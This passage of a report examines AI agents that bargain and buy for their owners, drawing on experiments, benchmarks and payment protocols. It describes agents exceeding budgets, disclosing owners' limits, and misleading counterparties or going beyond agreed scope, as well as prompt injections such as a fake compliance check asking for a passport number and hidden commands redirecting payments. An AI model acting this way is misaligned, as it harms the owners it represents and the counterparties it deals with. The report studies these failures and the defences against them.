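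An owner could miss a bad price. Suppose the seller of a broken bicycle would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80. At $38 the seller gets (38 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 16 per cent of the gain, and at $65 the seller gets 70 per cent. But both prices are above $30, and the bicycle sells either way. A seller who does not know the buyer's limit has no particular reason to think that $38 is poor.

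To judge the terms, the owner therefore needs to see a comparison price as well, such as what a similar bicycle sold for last week. Survey participants did have some comparison prices, because they saw the results of all four markets, and Celine may have seen both $38 and $65. But they were ranking whole bundles with different contents, and someone could sensibly prefer a bundle with a book they wanted to one with better prices. Asking people whether a single deal was fair also gives them little reason to look for the same item in another market. The comparison would probably be more useful on an approval screen, next to the price, when the owner has to decide.

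Survey participants judged finished deals, so the survey did not test what happens when an owner sees $38 before the deal is made and can tell the agent to try for more. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, much of the benefit of involving the user came from what the user told the agent.

Owners can judge some terms without any market data. One participant found, when he collected his purchases, that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it a little uncanny that Claude had guessed his taste so accurately from so little information, but conceded that a person would probably not have bought the same snowboard twice. A price ceiling would have prevented the purchase only if the snowboard had been too expensive. Asking the owner first would have prevented it at any price, because he knew he already had one.

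### Tough talk and minimum prices

Some owners tried to get better prices by telling their agents to be aggressive. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews, identify these participants and compare their results with everyone else's. Aggressive sellers' items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.43). The items that sold went for about $6 more, but their owners had also asked about $26 more on average. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.778).

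To allow for the asking prices, Anthropic looked at how much of the gap between the asking price and the seller's minimum each agent managed to keep:

share kept = (sale price − minimum price) / (asking price − minimum price)

An agent that lists a lamp at $20, with a minimum of $10, and sells it for $16 has kept 60 per cent of the gap between the two. On this measure, the advantage of aggressive sellers shrank to about $1, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.275). The dollar figure is hard to interpret because the measure is a fraction.

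The agents did follow instructions about style, as Rowan's cowboy shows. But participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison was not randomised, unlike the one between Opus and Haiku. Owners who asked for hard bargaining may have had different things to sell, or may have valued them more. Anthropic also notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that prompting strategies did affect how agents performed. Owners can most safely conclude that telling an agent to "negotiate hard" is a poor substitute for using a capable model or choosing a good asking price.

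The formula also shows that Anthropic had recorded minimum prices for the goods. If the agents received these in their prompts, they served as price floors. The share kept would be negative for any sale below the minimum, so the same data could show how often an agent broke its owner's limit. The report does not give this count or mention any software that checked prices before the agents agreed to them. The owners' general satisfaction suggests that bad breaches were rare, because a seller would probably remember having asked for at least $30, but some may still have occurred. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), some leading models often sold below their reservation cost, with error rates of up to 38.3 per cent.

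### A friendly market

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered to let software trade their belongings. They knew they would meet to exchange the goods, and some had asked their agents to be nice. Their employer supplied the spending money. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. It warns that agents elsewhere could meet counterparties who try to extract confidential information or hide instructions in their messages. Every agent ran on a Claude model, so the experiment provides little evidence of how Claude would fare against another company's agent.

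The small sums may partly explain why owners did not notice their losses. Few people would check whether a $12 item should have sold for $14.68. Someone selling a car for $12,000 would probably look up similar cars first, and might notice a price that was too low by the same proportion. But if the owner missed it, the loss would be much larger.

The Haiku deals in the survey were also hypothetical, because nobody carried out the trades from the mixed markets. Participants had some reason to take every result seriously, since they did not yet know which market was real, but they might have examined a poor price more closely after handing over the bicycle.

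Most participants said they would take part again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. They had got rid of things they did not want and spent almost no time haggling, which is much of what owners hope for from delegation. Their approval is weaker evidence that the agents bargained well, because the stronger model made little difference to their ratings.

Anthropic states that agents never went back to their owners for approval, and adds in a note that "this doesn't reflect how we think agents should be deployed in the real world". In another note, it writes that the details invented in the dog negotiation illustrate the risks of using such a system outside an experiment without additional safeguards. Neither note says whether those safeguards should include the owner's approval of each deal.

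## Laboratory tests: do agents keep to a budget?

Anthropic knew its employees' minimum prices but did not publish how often an agent sold for less than the minimum. Laboratory tests can count such breaches because the researchers set every limit and can read every message. In 2025, Zhu, Sun and colleagues counted them across thousands of simulated sales for their paper *The Automated but Risky Game*.

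### One car, five budgets

Zhu and colleagues collected details of 100 real electronic devices, vehicles and homes, and had language models buy and sell them. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the researchers instructed it in its prompt not to sell for less. Shops rarely publish what they pay, so the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to estimate the wholesale costs. It estimated $21,596 for a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995.

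The buyer's agent had a budget, which its prompt told it three times not to exceed. The researchers ran each product at five budgets.

| Budget | How the researchers set it | For the Camry | Prices that respect both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail price | $32,394 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
| Retail | Retail price | $26,995 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
| Mid | Halfway between cost and retail | $24,295.50 | $21,596 to $24,295.50 |
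| Wholesale | Cost | $21,596 | $21,596 only |
| Low | 0.8 × cost | $17,276.80 | None |

At the low budget, any sale breaks the buyer's limit, the dealer's, or both. A price of $17,000 is below the dealer's cost, $22,000 is over the buyer's budget, and $20,000 is both. The researchers included this budget to see whether the agents could walk away without a deal.

The tests covered nine models: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, for 50 of the products. That makes 9 × 9 × 50 × 5, or 20,250 negotiations, of at most 30 rounds each. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the tests still show what kinds of mistakes to look for.

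The agents could only send messages, so the researchers used GPT-4o to tell when a sale had happened. After each round, it extracted the price from the seller's message and judged whether the buyer's reply accepted it, rejected it or continued the haggling. Some apparent budget breaches may be GPT-4o's errors, since it could mistake a reply like "that could work" for acceptance. The researchers also told GPT-4o to ignore the price of extras. If an agent with the mid budget agreed to buy a $24,000 Camry and a $1,200 warranty, the test would record a purchase within budget, although the owner would be $904.50 over it.

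### Deals beyond the limit

Zhu and colleagues calculated these rates, among others:

- out-of-budget rate = sales above the buyer's budget / all negotiations
- out-of-wholesale rate = sales below the seller's cost / all negotiations
- overpayment rate = sales above the retail price / all completed sales

The out-of-budget and out-of-wholesale rates are percentages of all negotiations, including those that ended without a sale, so they understate how often completed sales broke these limits. If 100 negotiations produce 20 sales and 5 of those are over budget, the out-of-budget rate is 5 per cent, although 25 per cent of the purchases were over budget.

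No model exceeded a budget set at or above the retail price. The third column below therefore shows the breach rate for the three tighter budgets alone, which is the overall rate multiplied by five thirds.

| Model | Over budget, all budgets | Over budget, three tighter budgets | Below cost, all budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 0.6% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.9% | 0.87% |
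| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 2.8% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 3.6% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 4.6% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 5.0% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 8.0% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 10.4% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 19.6% | 7.91% |

The paper's text puts GPT-3.5's out-of-budget rate at over 10 per cent, but its table gives 6.25 per cent. The two figures are consistent if the text refers only to the tighter budgets.

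How often an agent overspends depends on the budget its owner sets. In this test, agents allowed to pay the retail price did not exceed their limit, even when they ran on Qwen2.5-7B. The risk was greatest for owners with less to spend, and the researchers single out people who are already short of money.

Better negotiators did not always keep to their budgets. o3 was the best negotiator overall but exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini completed few deals, which probably helped by giving it fewer chances to overspend. The weakest negotiators still had the worst records. Across six of the models, bargaining scores had a correlation of −0.67 with an index that combined budget and cost breaches with overpaying and endless haggling.

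Selling agents sold below cost most often at the low budget, where the buyer could not afford the product. Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5 per cent of these negotiations. o4-mini sold below cost only at this budget, so its overall rate of 0.31 per cent corresponds to about 1.6 per cent of the low-budget negotiations.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buying agent that overspent. The owner hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost about $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900. The agent could truthfully have reported a $100 discount, even though it had exceeded the budget by 80 per cent. The seller's cost was probably well above $500, so the agent should not have bought the phone.

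### Overpaying within the limit

An agent can also waste its owner's money without exceeding her limit. In an invented conversation about the Camry, a buyer's agent with the high budget of $32,394 asks for a discount on the retail price of $26,995. The seller's agent asks how much it has to spend, and it answers $32,394. The seller's agent then praises the car's features and offers it for $29,500, and the buyer's agent accepts because the price is within its budget.

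The owner pays $2,505, or 9.3 per cent, more than the advertised price. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from a copy of itself, it got an average discount of 6.11 per cent. That discount would have brought the Camry down to about $25,346, which is $4,154 less than the owner pays. But the purchase is $2,894 under budget, so a summary that mentioned only the budget would make it look like a success.

The agent treated its owner's $32,394 budget as the amount she was willing to pay. She would hardly have been willing to pay more than the retail price of $26,995 if she could buy the same car for that elsewhere. The budget was only a ceiling, and because it was above the retail price, it could not stop the agent from paying more than retail.

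GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen2.5 models sometimes overpaid in this way when they had large budgets. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and found that overpayment often followed an early question about the budget. The buyer's agent revealed the figure, the seller's agent aimed for that price, and the buyer's agent did not object.

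It is unclear whether these agents were told to keep the budget private. The prompt in the paper's main text tells the buyer's agent not to reveal it unless necessary, but the longer version in the appendix lacks that line. The researchers also did not rerun the same negotiations without the disclosure, so the sample can suggest a cause but not measure its effect.

Liu ran such a comparison with two small models from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. He inserted one sentence stating the owner's limit into the agent's first message, and only the counterparty could see the addition. When the negotiation ended in agreement both with and without the added sentence, and the agent had not revealed the limit by itself, the sentence cut the agent's share of the attainable gain by 30 to 32 percentage points. Liu's scripted counterparty exploits every disclosure, so this loss is close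 to the worst case.

One of Liu's episodes shows how easily an agent can do this. In a dispute over an internet bill, the company offered a credit of $140. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added, as a threat, that the customer would file a formal complaint if they could not agree on at least $145. The company then offered exactly $145. The agent ran on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the model that scored best in Liu's test.

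Buying agents may also overpay without revealing anything. Zhu and colleagues found that agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price below their limit, and that average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets. Part of that gap follows from the design, because a buyer with a budget of only $21,596 needs a 20 per cent discount to buy the Camry. The fairest comparison is between the retail and high budgets, since both allow any price up to retail.

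### What a weaker agent costs

To measure differences in skill in dollars, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. When R1 was both buyer and seller, the average price was $1,423,090, which mostly reflects the prices of the houses. Buyers using GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B paid about 2 per cent more, or roughly $30,000, and those using Qwen2.5-14B paid about 1 per cent more.

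Weaker sellers lost more. When GPT-3.5 sold to R1, the average price fell by 14.13 per cent, or about $201,000. That percentage refers to the sale price, although Stanford HAI describes it as up to 14 per cent of profit and the paper also says that the seller earns that much less. Profit falls by a much larger percentage, because the seller's costs stay the same.

At R1's average discount, for example, the dealer sells the Camry for $25,346 and makes $3,750. A price 14.13 per cent lower, about $21,764, cuts that profit by more than 95 per cent, to $168.

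The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's in the wider results. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller. One possible reason is that the retail price gives a weak buyer some protection, as a starting point to haggle down from, while a weak seller can keep conceding until it reaches its cost or goes below it.

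### Limits and newer models

The most direct evidence on limit breaches in models from 2026 comes from Liu, who tested 17 openly downloadable models from 2025 and 2026. The models agreed to terms worse than the owner's current limit in 1 to 26 per cent of episodes. The rate was 6 per cent or less for all but the two smallest Qwen3.5 models, which had rates of 13 and 26 per cent.

These rates are not directly comparable with those of Zhu and colleagues. Liu's agents mostly pursued refunds, bills and deposits, and a deal within the owner's limit was possible in 90 per cent of the scenarios, whereas no such deal existed at Zhu and colleagues' low budget. In both sets of tests, the smallest models were the least reliable, but even the more reliable agents occasionally broke limits. At a rate of 1 per cent, an agent that closes a thousand deals a year would break its owner's limit about ten times.

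In Liu's results, 16 of the 17 models revealed the owner's limit more often than they broke it. Forty-eight per cent of all their agreements involved a breach of the owner's instructions or confidences. Commands hidden in the counterparty's messages, such as a fake compliance check that asked for a passport number, were the most harmful form of pressure on average. They raised the share of episodes with a breach by 16 percentage points. Claims that an offer was about to expire made almost no difference.

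Liu did not test the leading commercial models, which companies offer only through their own services. In the earlier test by Zhu and colleagues, o3 bargained best but still broke its budget in 2.73 per cent of negotiations, so a more capable model may not solve the problem. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* lists accepting a deal worse than no deal among the ways an agent can destroy value for its firm.

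### When the limit covers more than a price

A price limit is easy to check, but owners often also care about delivery, returns or the length of a lease. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, built a test called AgenticPay around such terms. It has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental, some with one buyer and one seller and others with several of each. The agents see product pictures and propose full contracts in a fixed format. They close a deal only by proposing identical contracts, so no judge has to decide whether a reply like "that could work" counts as agreement.

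The test defines each side's gain as follows:

- buyer's gain = top price − price paid + value of the other terms to the buyer
- seller's gain = price paid − minimum price + value of the other terms to the seller

A contract is valid only if neither gain is negative. Suppose a buyer would pay at most $100 for a pair of shoes, and a ban on returns lowers their value to her by $10. If her agent buys them for $95 without returns, her gain is 100 − 95 − 10, or −$5, so she would have been better off not buying them. If fast delivery is worth $10 to her, buying them for $105 with fast delivery gives her a gain of $5, even though the price is above $100. A check that only compared the price with her $100 limit would approve the first purchase and block the second.

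AgenticPay's main score rewards contracts that produce a large total gain and split it evenly:

score = 0.99^(*t* − 1) × (20 + 320 × *r*ᵦ × *r*ₛ)

Here *t* is the round in which the agents agree, and *r*ᵦ and *r*ₛ are the buyer's and seller's gains as fractions of the largest possible total gain. An ideal contract agreed in the first round scores 100 if the gain is split evenly, and still scores 71 if the seller takes 80 per cent of it. A high score therefore does not show that a particular owner did well, and the test reports separate scores for buyers and sellers.

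Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 42.3, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 35.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.8. Two openly downloadable models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and InternVL3-38B, scored 25.1 and 22.9. Each model played both sides. The agents usually reached agreement, running out of time in at most 8.2 per cent of tasks, but their contracts left 33 to 43 per cent of the possible gain unused. They often missed exchanges such as a lower rent for a longer lease.

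The prompts give each agent its reservation price and tell it never to reveal it. Liu and colleagues do not report separately how often agents went beyond this price or revealed it, but their results suggest that invalid contracts were common for the weakest model, InternVL3-38B. It achieved 57 per cent of the possible gain on average in its agreements, but only 29 per cent over all tasks when failures and invalid contracts count as zero. This suggests that only about half its tasks produced a valid deal. The time limit can explain far fewer failures than that, though other errors may account for some of the rest.

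In a small safety test, a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but hid an extreme condition in the text, such as a right to refunds for a century or a rent frozen for life. Acting as sellers, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct consistently refused. This is encouraging, because a price floor would not have blocked these offers. But a promise like Friday delivery of the desk is much harder to recognise as a trap than a century of refunds.

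### Taking the first offer

An agent can keep to its budget and still choose badly among sellers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied this in a simulated market at Microsoft. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor, asked questions, received proposals and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

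Agents chose the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1's lowest rate was 60 per cent, and in that condition it chose the third proposal 13.3 per cent of the time.

Suppose a customer allows $15 for dinner, and proposals arrive at $14, $11 and $10. An agent that takes the first one stays within its limit but wastes $4. Businesses also learn that they earn more by answering quickly than by lowering their prices. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses to test whether the order of search results affected an agent's choice. If the proposals in the timing test were also equally good, taking the first one cost the customer nothing in that test, and doing so is harmful only in a market where later offers are better.

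When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned, and sometimes picked ones that did not suit the customer.

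Even a low-priced order could waste all the money spent on it, because an order in this market was worth something only if it included every dish and feature the customer had asked for. If a suitable dinner was worth $20 to her, a $10 order with the outdoor seating she wanted left her $10 better off, and the same order without it left her $10 worse off. A $15 budget would have allowed both orders.

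Fraudulent sellers also deceived some agents. False awards and invented reviews persuaded the weaker models to pay, and commands hidden in a business's description often led GPT-4o to send that business all its payments. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all these tricks, though it was among the models most likely to accept the first proposal.

### The person who writes the prompt

Most of these tests use prompts written by researchers, whereas real owners write their own. Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and compared the results with bargaining between people in the same market. The agents' results varied at least as much as those between people, even though the same software had replaced many different negotiators.

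*Agentic Interactions*, the paper on the experiment, reports that who designed an agent often mattered more than the information or code that the agents shared. Owners' gender and personality helped explain the results, though some patterns were the reverse of those between people. The agents had no information about these traits, so the explanation would have to lie in what different people wrote in their prompts. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes the prompts as carriers of human differences.

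Imas, Lee and Misra call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". Their abstract, quoted in the economics blog post *Agentic interactions* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), warns that it may become a new source of inequality. Anthropic's employees gained little by asking for tough bargaining, but Anthropic's comparison isolated that one trait, while Imas, Lee and Misra compared whole sets of instructions.

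Notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions* list strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, as bad prompts and a rich set of instructions as good ones. The notes include this in the reasoning behind the experiment, so it is weak evidence against stating a limit. But it fits the Camry example. "Spend no more than $32,394" gives an agent a limit but not the retail price, a description of a good deal or instructions on what to keep secret.

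### What a simulation leaves out

In the tests that set a budget or minimum price, the researchers supplied the figure and knew it was correct. A real owner may forget to give a limit, mistype it or change her mind. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o made up the wholesale costs, so a real dealer might have profited from some sales counted as "below cost" and lost money on some that were not.

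The simulated negotiations mostly end when the agents agree, so nobody has to deliver the car or live in the apartment. The tests also leave out the bad reviews an agent might get for cheating a counterparty and the goodwill a shop might gain by honouring a mistaken price. None of them includes outside pressure of the kind BMW Toronto faced, which reinstated its chatbot's offer after a broadcaster called. Nor do they cover what happens after a breach, when an owner might cancel at once and lose nothing.

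An agent may also behave differently when its owner is absent. Pan and colleagues found that agents misled or improperly pressured the counterparty, or went beyond the agreed scope, about twice as often when a simulated user was present, without getting better payouts. A test in which the agent works alone from written instructions would not detect this effect, and a simulated user can only approximate a person spending her own money.

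These gaps could make the measured rate of breaches too high or too low. Zhu and colleagues probably made breaches more common than they would be in ordinary shopping, because two of their five budgets were no higher than the seller's cost. On the other hand, nobody tried to trick their agents the way journalists talked Claudius into giving away its stock, and the agents' limits were stated plainly in a short prompt. Muse's message offering one of Robb's items for $100 less than his minimum shows that a product on the market can make this kind of mistake, but one case can't show how often it happens.

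To measure a rate for real owners, a company would have to compare their stated limits with the prices its agents agreed.

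## Limits fixed before the bargaining starts

Most of the agents in these tests got their limit from a sentence in a prompt, which a language model can fail to follow. Older bargaining software calculated its prices by formula, so it could not go past a limit. An owner today can combine the two by having a language model negotiate and ordinary code enforce the limit. Even a limit that never fails still allows many disappointing deals, and a simple economic model shows how many.

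### Kasbah's formula

Chavez and Maes, in *Kasbah*, gave each selling agent six settings: a desired price, a lowest acceptable price, a date to sell by, the shape of the price cut over time, whether the user had to approve the deal, and whether to send an email once the agents agreed. The agent opened at the desired price and came down to the lowest price by the deadline. With the simplest of the three shapes, a straight line,

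asking price = desired price − (desired price − lowest price) × (time elapsed / time allowed)

In a trial run with playing cards, one agent had 226 seconds to sell an ace of spades. Its asking price fell steadily over that time from 100, its desired price, to its floor of 50. After 96 seconds it was asking 100 − 50 × 96/226, or about 79. The buying agent had started at 70, with a ceiling of 110, and by then its own formula allowed it to pay about 83, so it accepted. If 50 was really the least the seller would take and 110 the most the buyer would pay, the seller got 29 of the 60 between them, or 48 per cent.

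The formula cannot produce a price below the floor before the deadline, whatever the buyer does. The agents could also ask each other only whether an offer was accepted, what the current price was and what item the other had in mind. An agent could not offer free delivery. A buyer's agent that asked for the price got the current asking price, never the floor.

People who tried the system were disappointed when an agent took an offer while a better one was available, which happened because agents accepted the first offer that met their asking price. Many wanted the agent to work out the desired price itself by looking at similar items. Chavez and Maes concluded that users wanted to instruct an agent as they would an estate agent, by telling it that the house is taking too long to sell and leaving the tactics to it. Language models can take instructions of this kind, but when a model writes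 its own messages, the formula no longer keeps its price above the floor.

### Walmart's smaller suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and could not negotiate properly with all of them. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, about 20 per cent, or some 20,000 companies, had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Hiring enough people to bargain with them would have cost more than it brought in.

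In 2019 Walmart licensed software from Pactum, a company that automates contract negotiations for large corporations. Covid-19 delayed the project. DeWitt (2022), who worked at Walmart International and co-wrote the article, revived it, and Walmart Canada began a pilot in January 2021. Walmart used suppliers' comments to improve the system, then introduced it in three other countries and planned to add more. It evidently thought the pilot had gone well, but DeWitt ran the project and so is not the most neutral judge of it.

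Fortune (2021) described Pactum's product, which negotiated with human suppliers, as artificial intelligence with a chatbot interface. The pilot took place nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared, when business chatbots mostly led people through prepared questions and choices. If Pactum's worked that way, a supplier could not have talked it into a term Walmart had not prepared, and keeping it within limits was much easier than it would be with an agent that composes its own replies.

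Pactum's customers now set rules and thresholds before a round of negotiations starts, and can set different limits for different regions or types of goods. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, anything outside the limits goes to the customer's staff. The paper suggests starting with about 150 negotiations. Companies differ in how much they rely on such limits. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's logistics centre, reports that Walmart lets AI agree replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. At Maersk, the shipping company, a human expert approves the final agreement.

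Preset limits work well for frequent purchases because the owner knows what she paid last month and can set a ceiling close to it. The woman selling her desk has no such record, so she has to guess what it will fetch. If she guesses cautiously, her floor will be so low that it rarely rules out an offer.

### A limit in the prompt and a limit in code

When an owner writes "never accept less than $160" in a prompt, the model receives that limit as text, along with everything the buyer writes. Its replies usually stay within the limit, but in Liu's tests even the best agents occasionally agreed to terms worse than their owner's limit. A fixed program that compares two numbers always gives the same result for the same two numbers, however persuasive the buyer is.

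The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's scheme for purchases by agents, relies on this difference. Its design assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in text that a model will read. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker, including the buyer's own agent. Under the protocol, only deterministic code may validate a purchase.

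It also matters when the code runs. The British shop had a working check, since its checkout rejected the invented discount code, but by then the customer had the discount in writing. To prevent unseen terms that break a limit, the check has to run before the agent's message leaves:

```
before a draft goes to the buyer:
    terms = what the offer form contains
            + what the draft promises or accepts,
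              read together with the buyer's messages
    net   = price - discounts - refunds - cost of extras

    if net < floor:                     block, request a new draft
    if terms include unlisted promises: hold for the owner
    if the draft reveals the floor:     block, request a new draft
    otherwise:                          send
```

The second line of the check, which covers the draft's wording, is the hard one. Suppose the desk seller's floor is $160. Her agent enters $165 in the offer form and writes underneath, "I'll give you $15 back in cash at the door, and I can bring it on Friday." A program that checked only the form would pass this offer, but the seller would be left with $125 after the refund and $25 for the van.

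The software has to work out what the agent's message means, given what the buyer last wrote. Searching the text for low numbers isn't enough. "I can't go down to $120" contains a number below the floor and is harmless. But if the buyer asks, "Would you take $120?" and the agent replies, "Sure, it's yours," the agent has agreed to sell the desk below the floor without writing any number.

A second language model could find the price in a message better than a search for numbers could. But it could misread the message, as GPT-4o may sometimes have done for Zhu and colleagues, or miss the same problems as the agent, as Claudius's manager did. The comparison with the floor would still be exact, but the price being compared could be wrong.

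An owner can avoid much of this by giving the agent less freedom to write. The model could choose a price, and code could insert it into a fixed sentence such as "I can offer the desk at $165, collection only." Any other message would have to come from a set of approved answers about the item's size and condition. This is close to Kasbah, but with more polite messages. The agent could not explain or persuade, so the owner may lose some sales, but the loss is probably small for a second-hand desk.

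### Signed mandates for an absent buyer

AP2 uses mandates to prove to shops and payment companies what a buyer has allowed. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. Earlier AP2 documentation described three types of mandate, including the Intent Mandate. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two, each of which can be open or closed.

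| Mandate | Open: the buyer's limits | Closed: one finished purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate, for the shop | Permitted shops and items | The exact basket, in a form the shop has signed |
| Payment Mandate, for the companies that handle the payment | Highest amount, permitted recipients, dates and cards | The exact amount, recipient and card |

A buyer who is present sees the finished purchase and signs the closed mandates herself. A buyer who wants to leave signs open ones, and her agent later signs the closed ones. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the instruction "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100" as a typical case. The sample files in the specification concern a dearer pair, a gold trainer that costs $199. Combined with AP2's *Flow Examples*, they give this sequence:

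1. The buyer tells the agent what she wants. The agent repeats its understanding of the task and drafts two open mandates, which allow one pair of the gold trainers, from one named shop, for at most $200.
2. A "trusted surface" displays the drafts. This is a screen that no language model controls. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* lists a bank's app, a digital wallet and a browser among the possibilities. The buyer confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so that no other software can use them. The buyer then leaves.
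3. The agent fills a basket. The shop replies with a signed checkout showing a total of $199, standard shipping and 30-day returns.
4. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Each contains hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, that tie it to this checkout and to the open mandate the buyer signed.
5. The agent sends both Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the buyer's payment details. Its code confirms that $199 is within the $200 limit and that the recipient is the named shop, and it issues a token for this payment.
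6. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop's code checks the basket against the permitted items and starts the payment. The shop's payment processor makes its own check, and the shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

The sample open mandates expire an hour after signing. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry period that lets the agent finish its task, but an agent waiting for a price to drop might need weeks. A shop that is unsure whether the purchase fits the buyer's limits can refuse to continue until she returns and approves the closed mandates.

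With this arrangement, an agent that has been tricked cannot spend $2,000 on the trainers. The designers claim only that the limits bound the worst case, and acknowledge that an agent may choose badly within them. For example, the $199 purchase passes every check even if another shop sells the trainers for $150.

The limits also don't cover all the terms of the sale. The signed checkout in the example includes the shipping and returns policies, but AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two limits for an open mandate, one on shops and one on items. If the shop had replaced "30-day returns" with "no returns", the agent could still have completed the purchase. Developers may define further limits, which could close this gap in the present version.

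A harder problem is that AP2 checks the payment, which comes after the bargaining. If the agent writes to the shop, "We'll take them at $250," the credential provider will refuse the payment, but the shop will already have the message. Whether the buyer is responsible for it depends on the rules of authority that decide cases like BMW Toronto's. AP2 would also have done little for Robb, because he was selling the keyboard and his agent made no payment.

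Other payment companies have similar plans. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the three companies are trying to make their agent protocols work together. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to find out what a consumer authorised an agent to do. Both efforts matter because a bank can enforce a buyer's limit only if it can read the record of that limit.

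### How much a floor saves

Even if the code works perfectly and no agent ever goes below its floor, the owner can still lose money on every sale above it. Economists study this as a problem of delegation, in which someone who knows less than her agent must decide which choices to allow it. Holmström set out the problem in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). Melumad and Shibano (1991) worked out which choices to allow when the two sides disagree in simple ways, and Alonso and Matouschek, in *Optimal Delegation* (2008), gave general conditions under which a plain limit is the best rule.

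Suppose the owner's ideal price, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. It depends on what the agent learns in the chat, such as how keen the buyer is, so the owner does not know it when she writes her instructions. The agent is soft and prefers a price of *x* − *b*, where *b* is at most one half. The owner's loss is the square of the gap between the agreed price and her ideal. A price above her ideal also counts as a loss, because it may drive away a buyer she wanted to keep.

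Without a floor, the agent always agrees to *x* − *b*, and the owner loses *b*² every time.

With a floor *f*, the agent agrees to *x* − *b* when that is above the floor, and to *f* otherwise. The floor therefore sets the price whenever *x* is below *f* + *b*. To find the expected loss, add up (*f* − *x*)² for ideal prices from 0 to *f* + *b*, and count the old loss of *b*² for the rest:

expected loss = (*f*³ + *b*³)/3 + *b*² × (1 − *f* − *b*)

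The slope of this expression as *f* rises is *f*² − *b*². It is negative while *f* is below *b* and positive afterwards, so the best floor is *f* = *b*, and the expected loss there is

*b*² − (4/3)*b*³

When the floor *f* sets the price, the owner's ideal price is somewhere between 0 and *f* + *b*. The floor should equal the average of those ideal prices, (*f* + *b*)/2, which happens only when *f* = *b*. In this version of the problem, the owner cannot do better with any other list of permitted prices.

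| Agent's softness, *b* | Best floor | Loss without a floor | Loss with the best floor | Reduction | Sales in which the floor sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 13% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 67% | 100% |

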